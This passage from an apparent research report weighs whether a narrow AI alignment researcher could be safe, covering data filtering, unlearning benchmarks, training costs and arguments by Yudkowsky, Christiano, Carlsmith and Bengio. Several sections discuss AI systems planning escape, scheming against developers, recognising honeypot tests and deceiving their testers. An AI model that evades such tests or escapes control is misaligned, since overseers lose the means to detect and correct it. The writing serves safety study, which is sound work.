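Roland and colleagues used a similar method to give one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module had nearly the same effect as leaving its subject out of training. When half of the training data had no labels, a model trained with ordinary filtering got 85% as far as an unfiltered model on the subjects it was not supposed to learn, while the modular model got 60% as far, measured by training progress as in the stories test. No one has tested the method on a frontier model, and the researchers do not know whether later training would undo the separation.

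### Removing knowledge after pretraining

Filtering can't help with models that have already finished pretraining, including the general models that now do research. Developers can instead try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's activations towards a random pattern when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps them close to what they were before on other text.

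*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a new unlearning method, REX, with RMU and eight others. The experiments used three models whose layers each contain many small networks called experts, only a few of which process any given token. REX adds eight experts to each layer and trains the model to send dangerous material to them. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light form of RMU to remove some of the dangerous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

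The researchers then gave the models 250 million tokens of ordinary training in following instructions, leaving out life-science material. They checked how much dangerous knowledge returned using WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. These are the results for the general model Qwen3.5:

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before further training | After further training |
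|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, trained further after losing the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, trained further with the experts attached, then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

After RMU, most of the knowledge came back even though the new training did not cover the subject, so RMU had apparently only suppressed it. REX did better, but its best result requires the developer to keep the deleted experts and reattach them during any later training, so that they absorb whatever the model relearns about the subject. Someone who downloaded only the reduced model could not do that, and would get a result closer to 63.0%. Another model, Intern-S2, rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even when Jin and colleagues reattached the experts.

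The models kept most of their general ability. Before the further training, REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, from 82.4% to 77.2%, and its score on school mathematics from 85.8% to 83.3%. Most of the loss on MMLU was in biology and health. Removing cybersecurity from Gemma 4, the third model, damaged a seemingly unrelated skill. Its mathematics score fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, although further training restored most of the loss.

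### Knowledge and planning

In the filtering and unlearning experiments, researchers removed knowledge of particular subjects. Some of the dangers that Leike described depend on such knowledge. For example, an AI system needs to know about software flaws to break into a computer. Roland and colleagues reduced their models' knowledge of cybersecurity, as did Jin and colleagues. But a system that tried to escape would also have to pursue a goal over many steps, anticipate obstacles and change its approach when something went wrong. None of the researchers tried to remove this general ability to plan.

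Planning would be hard to remove by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. Planning appears in recipes, novels, military histories and bug reports, so no similarly small set of documents contains most of what a model learns about it. Filtering has also been less reliable against general tendencies. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, some of their models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of such behaviour to avoid it.

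Rathi and Radford also note that their filter finds text about a subject, while a developer would ideally remove whatever text makes a model more capable of doing harm. For example, a model might become better at planning an attack by reading about chess or project management, and a filter that looks for dangerous subjects would keep text about both.

Even a perfect filter would conflict with the system's purpose, because research needs planning too. A model too bad at planning in general to plan an escape would also struggle to plan a long series of experiments. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap substantially. A developer might have to leave planning intact and remove only the knowledge that a dangerous plan would require.

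Alignment researchers need some of that knowledge for their work. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could make it harder for models to scheme against them by filtering out text about how people test and monitor AI, including descriptions of honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. Alignment researchers design these tests, so an AI researcher trained on the filtered text would initially lack knowledge of part of its field.

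The operators of a research assistant trained on filtered data could give it the missing papers when it needed them. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Additional safety training made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence the team tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. A research assistant has to read a great deal, so it could recover much of the missing knowledge as it worked unless its operators also restricted what it could look up.

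## Costs, markets and who would pay for a narrow researcher

Even if a developer could make a safe and useful alignment researcher by filtering a model's training data, someone would have to pay for it. That buyer would compare it with general-purpose models whose development other customers have already paid for.

### One training run, many customers

A model has a fixed cost, which its developer pays once to create it, and a running cost, which grows with use:

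cost per hour of use = fixed cost ÷ total hours of use + running cost per hour

The fixed cost of a general model is spread over all the hours that lawyers, students, programmers and others use it, so each user covers only a small part. Alignment researchers are a tiny share of the customers and get the model on the same terms as everyone else. If they were the only users, they would have to cover the whole fixed cost.

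Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the cost of the most expensive training run to date, which rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. The latest figure is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 and covers only the hardware and energy for the run itself. Developers also run many experiments to find out what to train. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for released models.

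Staff are another large expense. Epoch AI found in an earlier study that research staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. A narrow model would need many of the same engineers, so narrowing its training data would do little to reduce staff costs.

General models bring in enough money to support such spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier. That is about $500 million every three days. More than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), by two Epoch AI researchers, extrapolates from recent sales to estimate the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in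 August.

The companies spend most of this money. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing power for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers.

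Alignment research has much less to spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives Anthropic's own estimate for one week in July. We can only guess its dollar value. In 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers, so research took about 60% of the total. If that split still held in the third quarter of 2026, 6% of the research share would be about $360 million for that quarter. If research's share had halved as sales grew, the figure would be about $180 million. Safety work may also include more than alignment research, such as preventing misuse.

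Budgets outside the companies are smaller still. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large charitable funder of the field, planned to give about $40 million through a call for proposals in technical AI safety. That would not pay for one frontier training run. The organisations that could afford one are mostly AI companies, whose researchers can already use a frontier model for the cost of running it.

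A narrow researcher might not need training on that scale. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns from the leading companies what works could copy their results for a fraction of the original cost. But even a tenth of a $500 million run is $50 million, more than Open Philanthropy's whole call, and the buyer would get a model that few others wanted.

### Why demand for coding produces research assistants

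Programming appears to be the most important commercial use of these models, at least at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributes the company's growth to businesses wanting Claude for coding. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest driver, with sales running at more than $2.5 billion a year by February.

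Usage-based pricing gives Anthropic a reason to build agents that can work for a long time. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 examines the company's share prospectus in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Business users who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter, while the top 5% of those who did spent about 20 times as much. A coding agent that can work for hours on a customer's software earns far more than a chatbot that answers a few questions.

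Machine-learning research needs the same skill. Most of its experiments are programs that prepare data, train a model and measure the result, and researchers spend much of their time finding out why one failed. In the study of ten alignment failures, every method the agents submitted was a self-contained program that trained the target model and returned its new weights. An AI company that trains a model to repair a customer's payment software is therefore also teaching it to read unfamiliar code, run commands and recover from errors in a training script.

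The market rewards some research skills much more than others. Customers can usually tell whether a program works, and automatic tests can check this during training. Few customers pay for a model to judge whether an experiment was too small to support its conclusion. This fits the weak judgement of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, and Faraday's gains from training in judgement.

By late 2026 research ability was no longer just a by-product of commercial coding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. EconoTimes reports that in one week in July, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power, twice the share for safety work. Companies now have a direct commercial reason to improve research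 assistants, but they mainly want the research to produce more capable models.

### When a cheaper specialist would pay for itself

A buyer who wants a specialised model only to save money can use a simple rule. The model is worth building if

saving per hour × hours used per month × months before a better model overtakes it > extra cost of building it

The general agents in the study of ten alignment failures cost about $4 an hour to run. Suppose an organisation uses 100,000 agent-hours a month, enough to keep about 137 agents running continuously, and a specialised model does the same work equally well. Suppose the model also stays useful for six months, slightly longer than o1-ioi kept its lead over OpenAI's general models. Even if it cost nothing to run, it would save $4 × 100,000 × 6 = $2.4 million, so the organisation would lose money if building it cost more than that.

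Less generous assumptions shrink the figure:

| Change to the example | Most the specialist could save in six months |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million |
| The specialist costs $1 an hour to run | $1.8 million |
| The price of equally good general models falls by 47% a quarter | about $1.4 million |
| A general model at one-sixth of the price is good enough | $0.4 million |

The 47% comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which measured how quickly the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen since 2023 on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, the price falls about thirteenfold in a year. If the price of general research agents fell as quickly, even a specialist that ran for free and was never overtaken would save only about $1.9 million in total, because the general agents would soon cost almost nothing to run.

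Research agents may not follow this trend exactly, since none of the five benchmarks measures research. Buyers also tend to move to better models instead of running last year's for less. But prices for current models are falling too. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, the previous model (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

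The one-sixth in the last row comes from *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, where Martindale (2026) writes that mid-range general models offer about 90% of the capability of the best ones at one-sixth of the price. A specialised model should therefore be compared with the cheapest general model that can do the job. Research may well need the missing 10%, in which case a mid-range model would not be good enough.

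### Better research is worth more than cheaper research

Running costs matter less once people's time is counted. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so six minutes of a researcher's time was worth $15. If a specialised agent saved people six minutes more per hour of its work than a general one, the gain at 100,000 agent-hours a month would be $9 million over six months, nearly four times the largest possible saving on running costs. A gain that large requires enough researchers to benefit from it, because the agent would have to save an extra 10,000 hours of human work a month, about what 60 people do full time.

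Quality can just as easily count against a specialist. If its results needed two extra minutes of checking for each hour of work, the checking would cost $5. That is more than the general agent's entire running cost, so the specialist would be a worse deal even if it were free to run.

It is hard to say which side of this line Faraday falls on, because Falck and colleagues did not measure how much human time its higher scores would save. Choosing a better experiment could save weeks, but some improvements, such as a neater figure, might save no time.

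Most users in other fields would gain little from a model that was better only at alignment research, so its developer would have few customers. The best ones would be the large AI companies, which have the most researchers and computing power, but they also have the records needed to train such a model themselves.

### Why buyers may not pay for safety

The argument for a narrow researcher rests mainly on safety, which the rule above leaves out. Safety can be added as an expected benefit:

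expected benefit = reduction in the chance of a disaster × harm the disaster would do

Suppose a narrow researcher costs $10 million more than a general one and lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the expected benefit to society is $100 million, so society should pay the extra $10 million. But if a company would bear only 1% of the harm, its expected benefit is $1 million, so on financial grounds it should refuse. These numbers are invented, but the gap is real because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much harm it does to others.

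Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Competition makes the problem worse. If one company pays for a safer researcher and works more slowly as a result, its rivals benefit from the lower risk without paying for it. They may also overtake it, which would reduce the benefit if their own systems were less safe. Safety is also hard to sell because a company that had made its model safer would struggle to prove it. A customer can check in an afternoon how well a model programs, but no test can show that it would never deceive its operators.

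Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which gives it some room to spend on other people's safety. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty lets directors accept lower profits, but it does not specify how much they should spend on safety or whether a narrow researcher would be a good use of the money.

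Companies do sometimes bear costs for safety benefits they can't sell. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It did so despite the October prospectus, which Mowshowitz took to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. But a delay only postpones the company's product, while a narrow researcher would require it to pay for a second model that competes with its own.

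Governments and charities are the natural buyers of benefits that everyone shares. A government could pay for the narrow model directly, or make companies responsible for more of the harm they might cause, which would raise the $1 million in the example. Several companies could also split the cost, since they would all benefit.

### What favours specialised models

Small models generally cost less to run because they take up less memory and do less calculation for each word. Fast memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. For an organisation that cannot get enough chips, the number of agents it can run on them may matter more than the price per hour.

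However, many small models are general, and a specialised system can be expensive if, like NVIDIA's olympiad entry, it makes hundreds of attempts at each problem. Specialisation saves money when it lets a small model do work that would otherwise need a large one. Bridgewater's model did this for sorting documents, but Faraday did it only partly, because it still needs GPT-5.5 for the code.

Models with downloadable weights reduce the cost of building a specialist. Inherent built Faraday on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model whose pretraining Alibaba had already paid for. The specialist therefore benefits from the same sharing of fixed costs that favours general models.

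Falck and colleagues' setup gives a rough idea of what such training costs. Eight attempts at each of 242 tasks, each using a seventh of an H200 chip for up to an hour, require at most 277 chip-hours for the experiments, or about a day and a half on eight chips. The judge then examined every attempt three times, for ten minutes each time. If the coding agent and the judge each cost $4 an hour, like the agents in the study of ten alignment failures, they would add about $12,000 for one pass through the tasks. A hundred passes would cost about $1.2 million, half of the largest saving in the break-even example. Staff and the running and updating of Faraday's own model would cost extra.

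Human judgements were cheap by comparison. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 a task and collected 117 rankings, or about £17,500 before bonuses if each ranking counted as one task. They used these rankings to check the AI judge. Training directly on expert judgements, as Bridgewater did, would take many more.

Some organisations also need a private system. A hospital may be unable to send patients' records to an outside company, and an AI developer may not want a competitor to see its unpublished training methods. Alignment researchers have another reason to keep their work private, because a future model trained on the details of a deception test may learn to recognise the test. Mowshowitz lists Claude Fable's data retention rules among Anthropic's difficulties in the third quarter, so privacy concerns seem to affect sales.

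An organisation can have a private system without specialising it, by downloading a general model and running it on its own computers. But it can then also train the model on records it would never give a supplier. For an alignment team, these might include years of abandoned experiments and the reasons for dropping them.

### Drexler's forecast of many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI would probably take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a part. Together they could do everything people wanted done, including developing new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any single system having a broad ability to act or goals of its own. Drexler thought a unified general agent would offer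 buyers little that a collection of services could not.

This was a reasonable forecast at the time. Most successful AI systems had been trained for one job, and companies usually built separate models for translation, speech and recognising images. Drexler also expected some services to know about other subjects. He pointed out that translating arbitrary text takes wide knowledge of the world, even though translation is a limited task.

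Today's market looks partly like the one he described. Businesses buy tools that may do only one job, such as coding, customer service or searching medical literature. AI also does a growing share of AI research inside companies, largely through agents that carry out assigned tasks. But many of these tools run on the same few general models, which software and instructions confine to a particular job. The tools have narrow permission in the sense used earlier, but the models they run on can do a wider range of work.

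In his forecast, Drexler did not anticipate how cheaply one broad model could be put to many uses. Once a company has paid for pretraining, a new service may need only a scaffold and some instructions, while a separately trained model would need its own data, engineers and training run. Customers have also wanted agents that can take on a whole project. According to the Chinese article, Anthropic's prospectus presents chatbots and assistants built into single programs as earlier steps toward virtual colleagues that pursue a goal for a long time.

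This affects the safety that Drexler hoped for. If many services depend on one model, a fault in that model can appear in all of them at once. A research agent and the monitor that checks its code may miss the same problems, as might have happened in the study of ten alignment failures, where Claude Opus 4.8 did both jobs. Cheap specialisation of open models could bring the market closer to Drexler's picture, but specialists that all start from the same open model may still share its faults.

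### Training from scratch and adapting an existing model

Cost is a strong explanation for why hardly anyone has trained a capable research model from scratch on narrow material. A developer would have to pay for its own pretraining, experiments and engineers, sell the result to a small field, and expect general models to catch up within months. Cheaper computing would reduce the developer's costs, but also those of its general-purpose competitors.

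Cost is a much weaker explanation for the shortage of research assistants made by adapting existing models. A large AI company or a well-funded startup could easily afford training on the scale of Faraday's. More likely explanations are that good training tasks are scarce, that companies doubt how long a specialist's lead would last, or that they add the same training to their general models. Adaptation leaves most of the original model's abilities in place, though, so this affordable kind of specialist offers little of the safety that a narrow researcher is supposed to provide.

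Filtering pretraining data falls between the two. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filter itself costs little, but a company that wanted both a filtered and an ordinary model would have to pay for two pretraining runs. It could sell only the filtered model, but it might then lose customers who want the knowledge the filter removed. Programmers, for example, need to know about software flaws to fix them.

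The modular method that Roland and colleagues tested would avoid the second run. A company could train one model, sell it to programmers with the cybersecurity module attached, and give its alignment team a version without the module. The team would share the cost of pretraining with the other customers. If the method works on frontier models, a research assistant with some dangerous knowledge removed, such as how to break into computers, could cost little more than an ordinary one.

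## Whether the record counts against the narrow-researcher plan

The history of AI research assistants suggests a simple argument against trying to build a narrow one for alignment:

1. The AI systems that have helped most with machine-learning and alignment research have been general-purpose models.
2. They were general-purpose because research requires broad abilities.
3. Any system with abilities that broad is dangerous.
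4. So nobody can build an AI researcher that is useful and also safe because it is narrow.

The argument holds only if "broad" means the same thing in each of its claims. The historical claim, that useful research assistants have so far been general-purpose models, is largely true. Claude did the work in the weak-to-strong trial and in the study of ten alignment failures, and Faraday, the purpose-built assistant that beat Claude, began as a general model. Adam, the yeast-genetics robot, is an exception, but its designers first had to write out the relevant biology in formal logic. The claims about what research requires and what makes a system dangerous are harder to defend.

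### How much the record can show

Researchers may have ended up with general models because research needs broad abilities, because a narrow researcher would cost too much, or because hardly anyone has tried to build one. Bayes' rule shows how far the record should move someone from one explanation towards another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if narrow researchers are impossible ÷ chance of the record if they are possible)

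Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that narrow researchers cannot work and that they could work but nobody has funded one. If they cannot work, every useful assistant so far had to be general. If they only lack funding, there was still perhaps an 80% chance of that outcome. The record is therefore 1.25 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.8) if narrow researchers cannot work, which raises the probability that they cannot from 50% to about 56%.

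Now suppose that several well-funded teams had tried for years and had nothing useful to show for it. If narrow researchers were possible, at least one team would probably have succeeded, so the chance of seeing only general models might be 20%. The ratio would then be 5, and the belief in impossibility would rise from 50% to about 83%. The same calculation works for people who start with other opinions:

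| Belief that narrow researchers are impossible, before seeing the record | After, if few have tried | After, if many have tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 56% |
| 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why the number of attempts matters so much. When few people have tried the narrow-researcher plan, the record should barely change anyone's view of whether it can work.

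Few people have tried to train a narrow research model. Galactica, in 2022, came closest to a capable one trained from scratch on research material. No one has announced an alignment researcher trained that way at the scale of a frontier model. We also can't tell from the record whether such a model is impossible or just too expensive, because researchers would have ended up with only general models in either case. Evidence on that question has to come from training experiments and budgets.

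More teams have adapted general models into research specialists, and several of them did well. Their results support specialisation but provide little evidence about narrowness, because the specialists kept most of the general models' abilities.

### Yudkowsky's case that a useful researcher would be dangerous

The argument also assumes that the breadth research requires is the same breadth that makes an AI dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known defender of something like this view. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that the best methods for solving the problems we want solved also work on problems we would rather an AI left alone. He compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the skill is the same.

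Yudkowsky accepts that a weak system can be safe, but thinks it would not help enough. Other developers would soon build something stronger, so the first developer needs an AI that can do something large enough to stop them, which he calls a pivotal act. He thinks no AI strong enough to do that is weak enough to be safe. He also argues that people could not make such an AI safe by checking its plans first, because if they can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field.

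Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, apply this reasoning to alignment research in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that serious attempts to solve alignment tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence, and that scientists have made little progress toward one in seventy years. They conclude that an AI able to supply that understanding would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence* replies that Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to be reasoning within MIRI's framework, even though they tried in the book to adopt a broader one, closer to that of mainstream AI researchers. It also objects to their account of how slow progress has been.

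Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about an AI that could solve the whole alignment problem. An agent that trains sycophancy out of a small model is not a counterexample, because nobody thinks that solves alignment. But it does show that an AI well below the level of capability they describe can do some useful alignment research. How much that matters depends on whether many such contributions would add up to a solution or leave the hard part unsolved.

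The comparison with cars fits some abilities better than others. Virology knowledge turned out to be fairly easy to separate from the rest of what a small model knows, so in that respect developers can build something like a car that drives only on certain roads. Planning fits Yudkowsky's example better, because research and escape both require it.

### Narrow systems can be dangerous too

A model's breadth is also a poor measure of its danger. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that someone who already has the expertise to make a biological weapon would need only a model with strong biological abilities. A model that was good only at hacking could also cause serious damage. The article accepts that some risks, such as people losing control of AI, do depend on general ability. The narrow-researcher plan mainly addresses those risks, so it could reduce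 them and still produce a model that a malicious person could use.

Alignment research is an awkward specialty for a narrow AI researcher because knowledge of the field can itself be dangerous. Carlsmith discusses the worry that alignment research requires an AI to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security, and agrees that this makes it riskier to automate than many narrower sciences. Even a system that knew only how AI models deceive their testers would have the knowledge it needed to deceive its own testers.

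The best-known supporters of narrow AI usually have other fields in mind. Max Tegmark, who worked on the parity experiments, and Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, want developers to build more specialised tools like AlphaFold instead of general AI. Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would find a powerful tool that lacks one of these much more acceptable.

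Even Yudkowsky has said that a law against powerful AI could exempt systems that work only on biology and were never trained on internet text. He hoped that biology might lead to ways of making people more intelligent, and that these people would have a better chance of solving alignment. People who disagree about much else in AI safety can therefore agree that some narrow AI is worth building, but they disagree about whether it is suited to alignment research.

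### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was more hopeful about AI assistance. In a 2022 online discussion of Leike's minimal viable product for alignment, he said getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as people doing the research themselves. He noted that Yudkowsky had consistently expected any AI smart enough to help with alignment to already be trying to kill people, and he thought Yudkowsky had never really explained why.

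Christiano guessed that the view rested on a belief that AI could improve itself explosively before it became good at other kinds of research, which would leave people no chance to use it as an assistant. He expected self-improvement to become critical only around the time AI was better than people at advancing AI. He also thought that some of Yudkowsky's related predictions looked worse in hindsight. Yudkowsky had expected AI to find human language very hard to understand, and had suggested that understanding it might require reasoning about how to achieve goals. Language models then learned to understand language well enough for most purposes without showing signs of wanting to harm anyone.

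The years since 2022 have mostly favoured Christiano on this narrower point. AI agents are now useful in alignment research, and they reached that stage before any explosive self-improvement. But Christiano also listed several ways in which relying on AI could go wrong, and most of them remain possible:

- AI systems might be better at causing trouble than at alignment research, and so become catastrophically risky before they had solved the problem.
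- People might be unable to tell real progress from work that only looks good. Doing more alignment research themselves would help them to recognise it.
- Some research has to happen in sequence, with each step depending on the last. A large number of AI researchers arriving late could not fully make up for work that people had failed to do earlier.
- Alignment might have no solution. Learning this early would give people time to avoid building the most dangerous kinds of AI.

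A narrow researcher would mainly help with the imbalance between causing trouble and doing research. It would not help with work that has to be done in sequence, and could make that problem worse if people put off their own research while waiting for the system.

Another participant in the same discussion listed what Leike's plan needed to succeed. Developers would have to build models that could do alignment research, were not dangerous, and responded well enough to human supervision to give useful results. They would have to do this before anyone built a model that current alignment methods could not make safe. They would also need enough time with these models, or a large enough speed-up from them, to make about as much progress as the field had made in its history.

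Today's general models nearly meet the conditions about usefulness and supervision, at least when a program can score the work. The conditions about time are more doubtful. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the useful period may be short, and nobody has measured whether alignment research has sped up as much.

None of these conditions requires the researcher to be narrow. Narrowness would make it easier to build a model that was not dangerous, but building a separate model takes time. A safe specialist that arrived a year after dangerous general models would miss the period in which it was supposed to help. The same participant, though sympathetic to the plan, saw making a model narrow as an unsolved research problem, and suggested studying how to make models strong in some fields and weak in others, and collecting better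 training data on alignment.

### Research that experiments can check

How broad a researcher must be depends on the research it does. Carlsmith sorts research by how people check the results. In the easiest cases, success is a number going up, such as the share of a gap closed in the study of ten alignment failures. Much of biology and physics is harder to judge because scientists have to interpret each experiment, but further experiments can test the interpretation. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment work in this group and calls that work empirical. He calls research conceptual when no experiment or formal proof can settle the question in time, so people can only think and argue about it. His standard example is philosophy. The conceptual work in alignment includes deciding which threats to prepare for and how to build an overall case that a system is safe.

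A highly abstract theory can still count as empirical by this definition. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it made predictions that astronomers could test. Carlsmith uses this example to argue against the idea that aligning a superintelligence must depend on philosophical insights that no experiment could confirm.

General models have done best on the work that is easiest to check. They beat the human baselines when a program scored each attempt, but did badly when Kirgis and colleagues asked them to decide what an experiment showed. None of the trials tested purely conceptual alignment research, so the record cannot show whether general models are good at it, let alone whether a narrower system would be worse.

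Carlsmith thinks empirical research might be enough to produce a safe AI researcher as good as the top human experts. That system could then run many experiments on how to supervise AI, including on conceptual questions. If he is right, the narrow-researcher plan becomes more plausible, because its first system would need only the skills of an experimenter and could leave strategy and most questions about human behaviour to people. But people or a broader AI would still have to do the conceptual work eventually, and people would be slower.

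Carlsmith, like Leike, doubts that a research AI needs long-term goals. Some people believe that any AI able to do science as well as top human researchers would scheme, or secretly work towards its own ends. Carlsmith notes that this belief implies a strong prediction about which science people can do with AI that does not scheme. Current agents are not yet a proper test of that prediction, because they remain worse than top human researchers at open-ended work.

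### Bengio's alternative

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the *International AI Safety Report*, accepts breadth but tries to remove agency. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI that would know about many subjects but have no goals of its own. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, the pursuit of goals, and affordances, which are the system's means of affecting the world. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

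LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical case, published in July, for the system's safety. LawZero worries that a model trained to imitate people will pick up human drives, and that a model rewarded for pleasing people will learn to manipulate them, so its method changes both kinds of training. It labels the training text to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The model can then treat an expression of anger or ambition as a fact about the writer to explain, instead of something to copy.

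The method also rewards the model for how well its hypotheses explain the evidence, not for what happens after people hear its answers. LawZero calls this consequence invariance. For example, a model rewarded for correctly predicting whether a bank will fail might learn to predict failure confidently enough to start a panic that makes the prediction come true. Under LawZero's method, starting the panic would not increase the model's reward.

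Separate, inspectable code handles searches and other actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that the system rates as too risky. LawZero argues that causing serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and that training penalises the errors this would require. It concludes that, under the conditions stated in the paper, the chance of accidentally training a dangerous predictor is extremely small. But the argument rests on assumptions that LawZero still wants to test experimentally. It also does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor as a component.

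The last of these limits matters most for research. LawZero expects Scientist AI to suggest hypotheses in many fields, including AI safety, but someone has to run the experiments and decide what to try next. The system is a very knowledgeable adviser if people do this, but if software lets it choose and run hundreds of experiments by itself, the result is an agent that the safety case doesn't cover. LawZero is studying how to extend the system in this direction. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* criticises the proposal for not addressing the consequences of success.

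Bengio's Scientist AI has no record as a research assistant yet. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and that in November 2026 it was still building the system, which it planned to use as a guardrail for other AI. Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany agreed in September to give LawZero up to C$300 million to speed up the work. Governments will apparently pay for an unusual AI design whose main selling point is safety, so a narrow researcher might find public money too. The usefulness of current general models doesn't count against Scientist AI any more than it counts against a narrow researcher, because neither system exists yet.

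### A researcher trained only for research

The record also provides very little evidence about whether a developer could train a useful alignment researcher from scratch on narrow material, since almost nobody has tried. Better reasons to doubt it are the results of the parity experiments, the small amount of writing on alignment and the lack of other customers to share the cost.

Together these make it unlikely that training a model only on alignment papers will soon produce a good researcher. They don't rule out training one on a wider range of material that includes ordinary language, mathematics, programming, statistics and the natural sciences but excludes material on manipulating people or attacking computers. That training would still be far broader than AlphaFold's. The resulting model might be a competent experimenter, but it would know less about deception and be worse at investigating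 it.

This version has the strongest case for being safe because it is unable to do harm, but that case is incomplete. A system trained this way would still need to plan, and it might work out some of the missing knowledge, especially if it were more capable than today's models. Such a system is possible in principle, but no one has shown that it works in practice. It would probably also arrive too late to be of much use unless a public funder supported it or the development of general models slowed for a long time.

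### A general model with abilities removed

A researcher that starts with broad training but lacks particular dangerous knowledge has better prospects. Filtering and separate modules have worked for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity in models of up to several billion parameters. If separate modules also work in frontier models, such a researcher could be fairly cheap to build.

A narrow research assistant could be safer in specific ways. If it knows little about dangerous viruses, it is less useful to someone who steals it or tricks it into helping. Removing its knowledge of software flaws would make it harder for the assistant to break into computer systems, although an assistant that regularly writes and repairs code could probably rediscover some of those flaws.

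No one has shown how to remove a model's ability to plan, deceive or persuade while keeping the skills of a good researcher. Removing knowledge is a worthwhile extra safeguard, and the usefulness of unfiltered models is no argument against it. But removing knowledge does not make a frontier model safe even if it tried to cause harm.

Carlsmith's argument for using general models depends partly on the lack of such filtering. He points out that frontier models have already read about psychology, computer security and AI alignment, so asking them to work on alignment adds relatively little risk. If developers start to filter out those subjects, an alignment assistant will add more risk, because it will need knowledge that other models no longer have.

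### A general model confined to research

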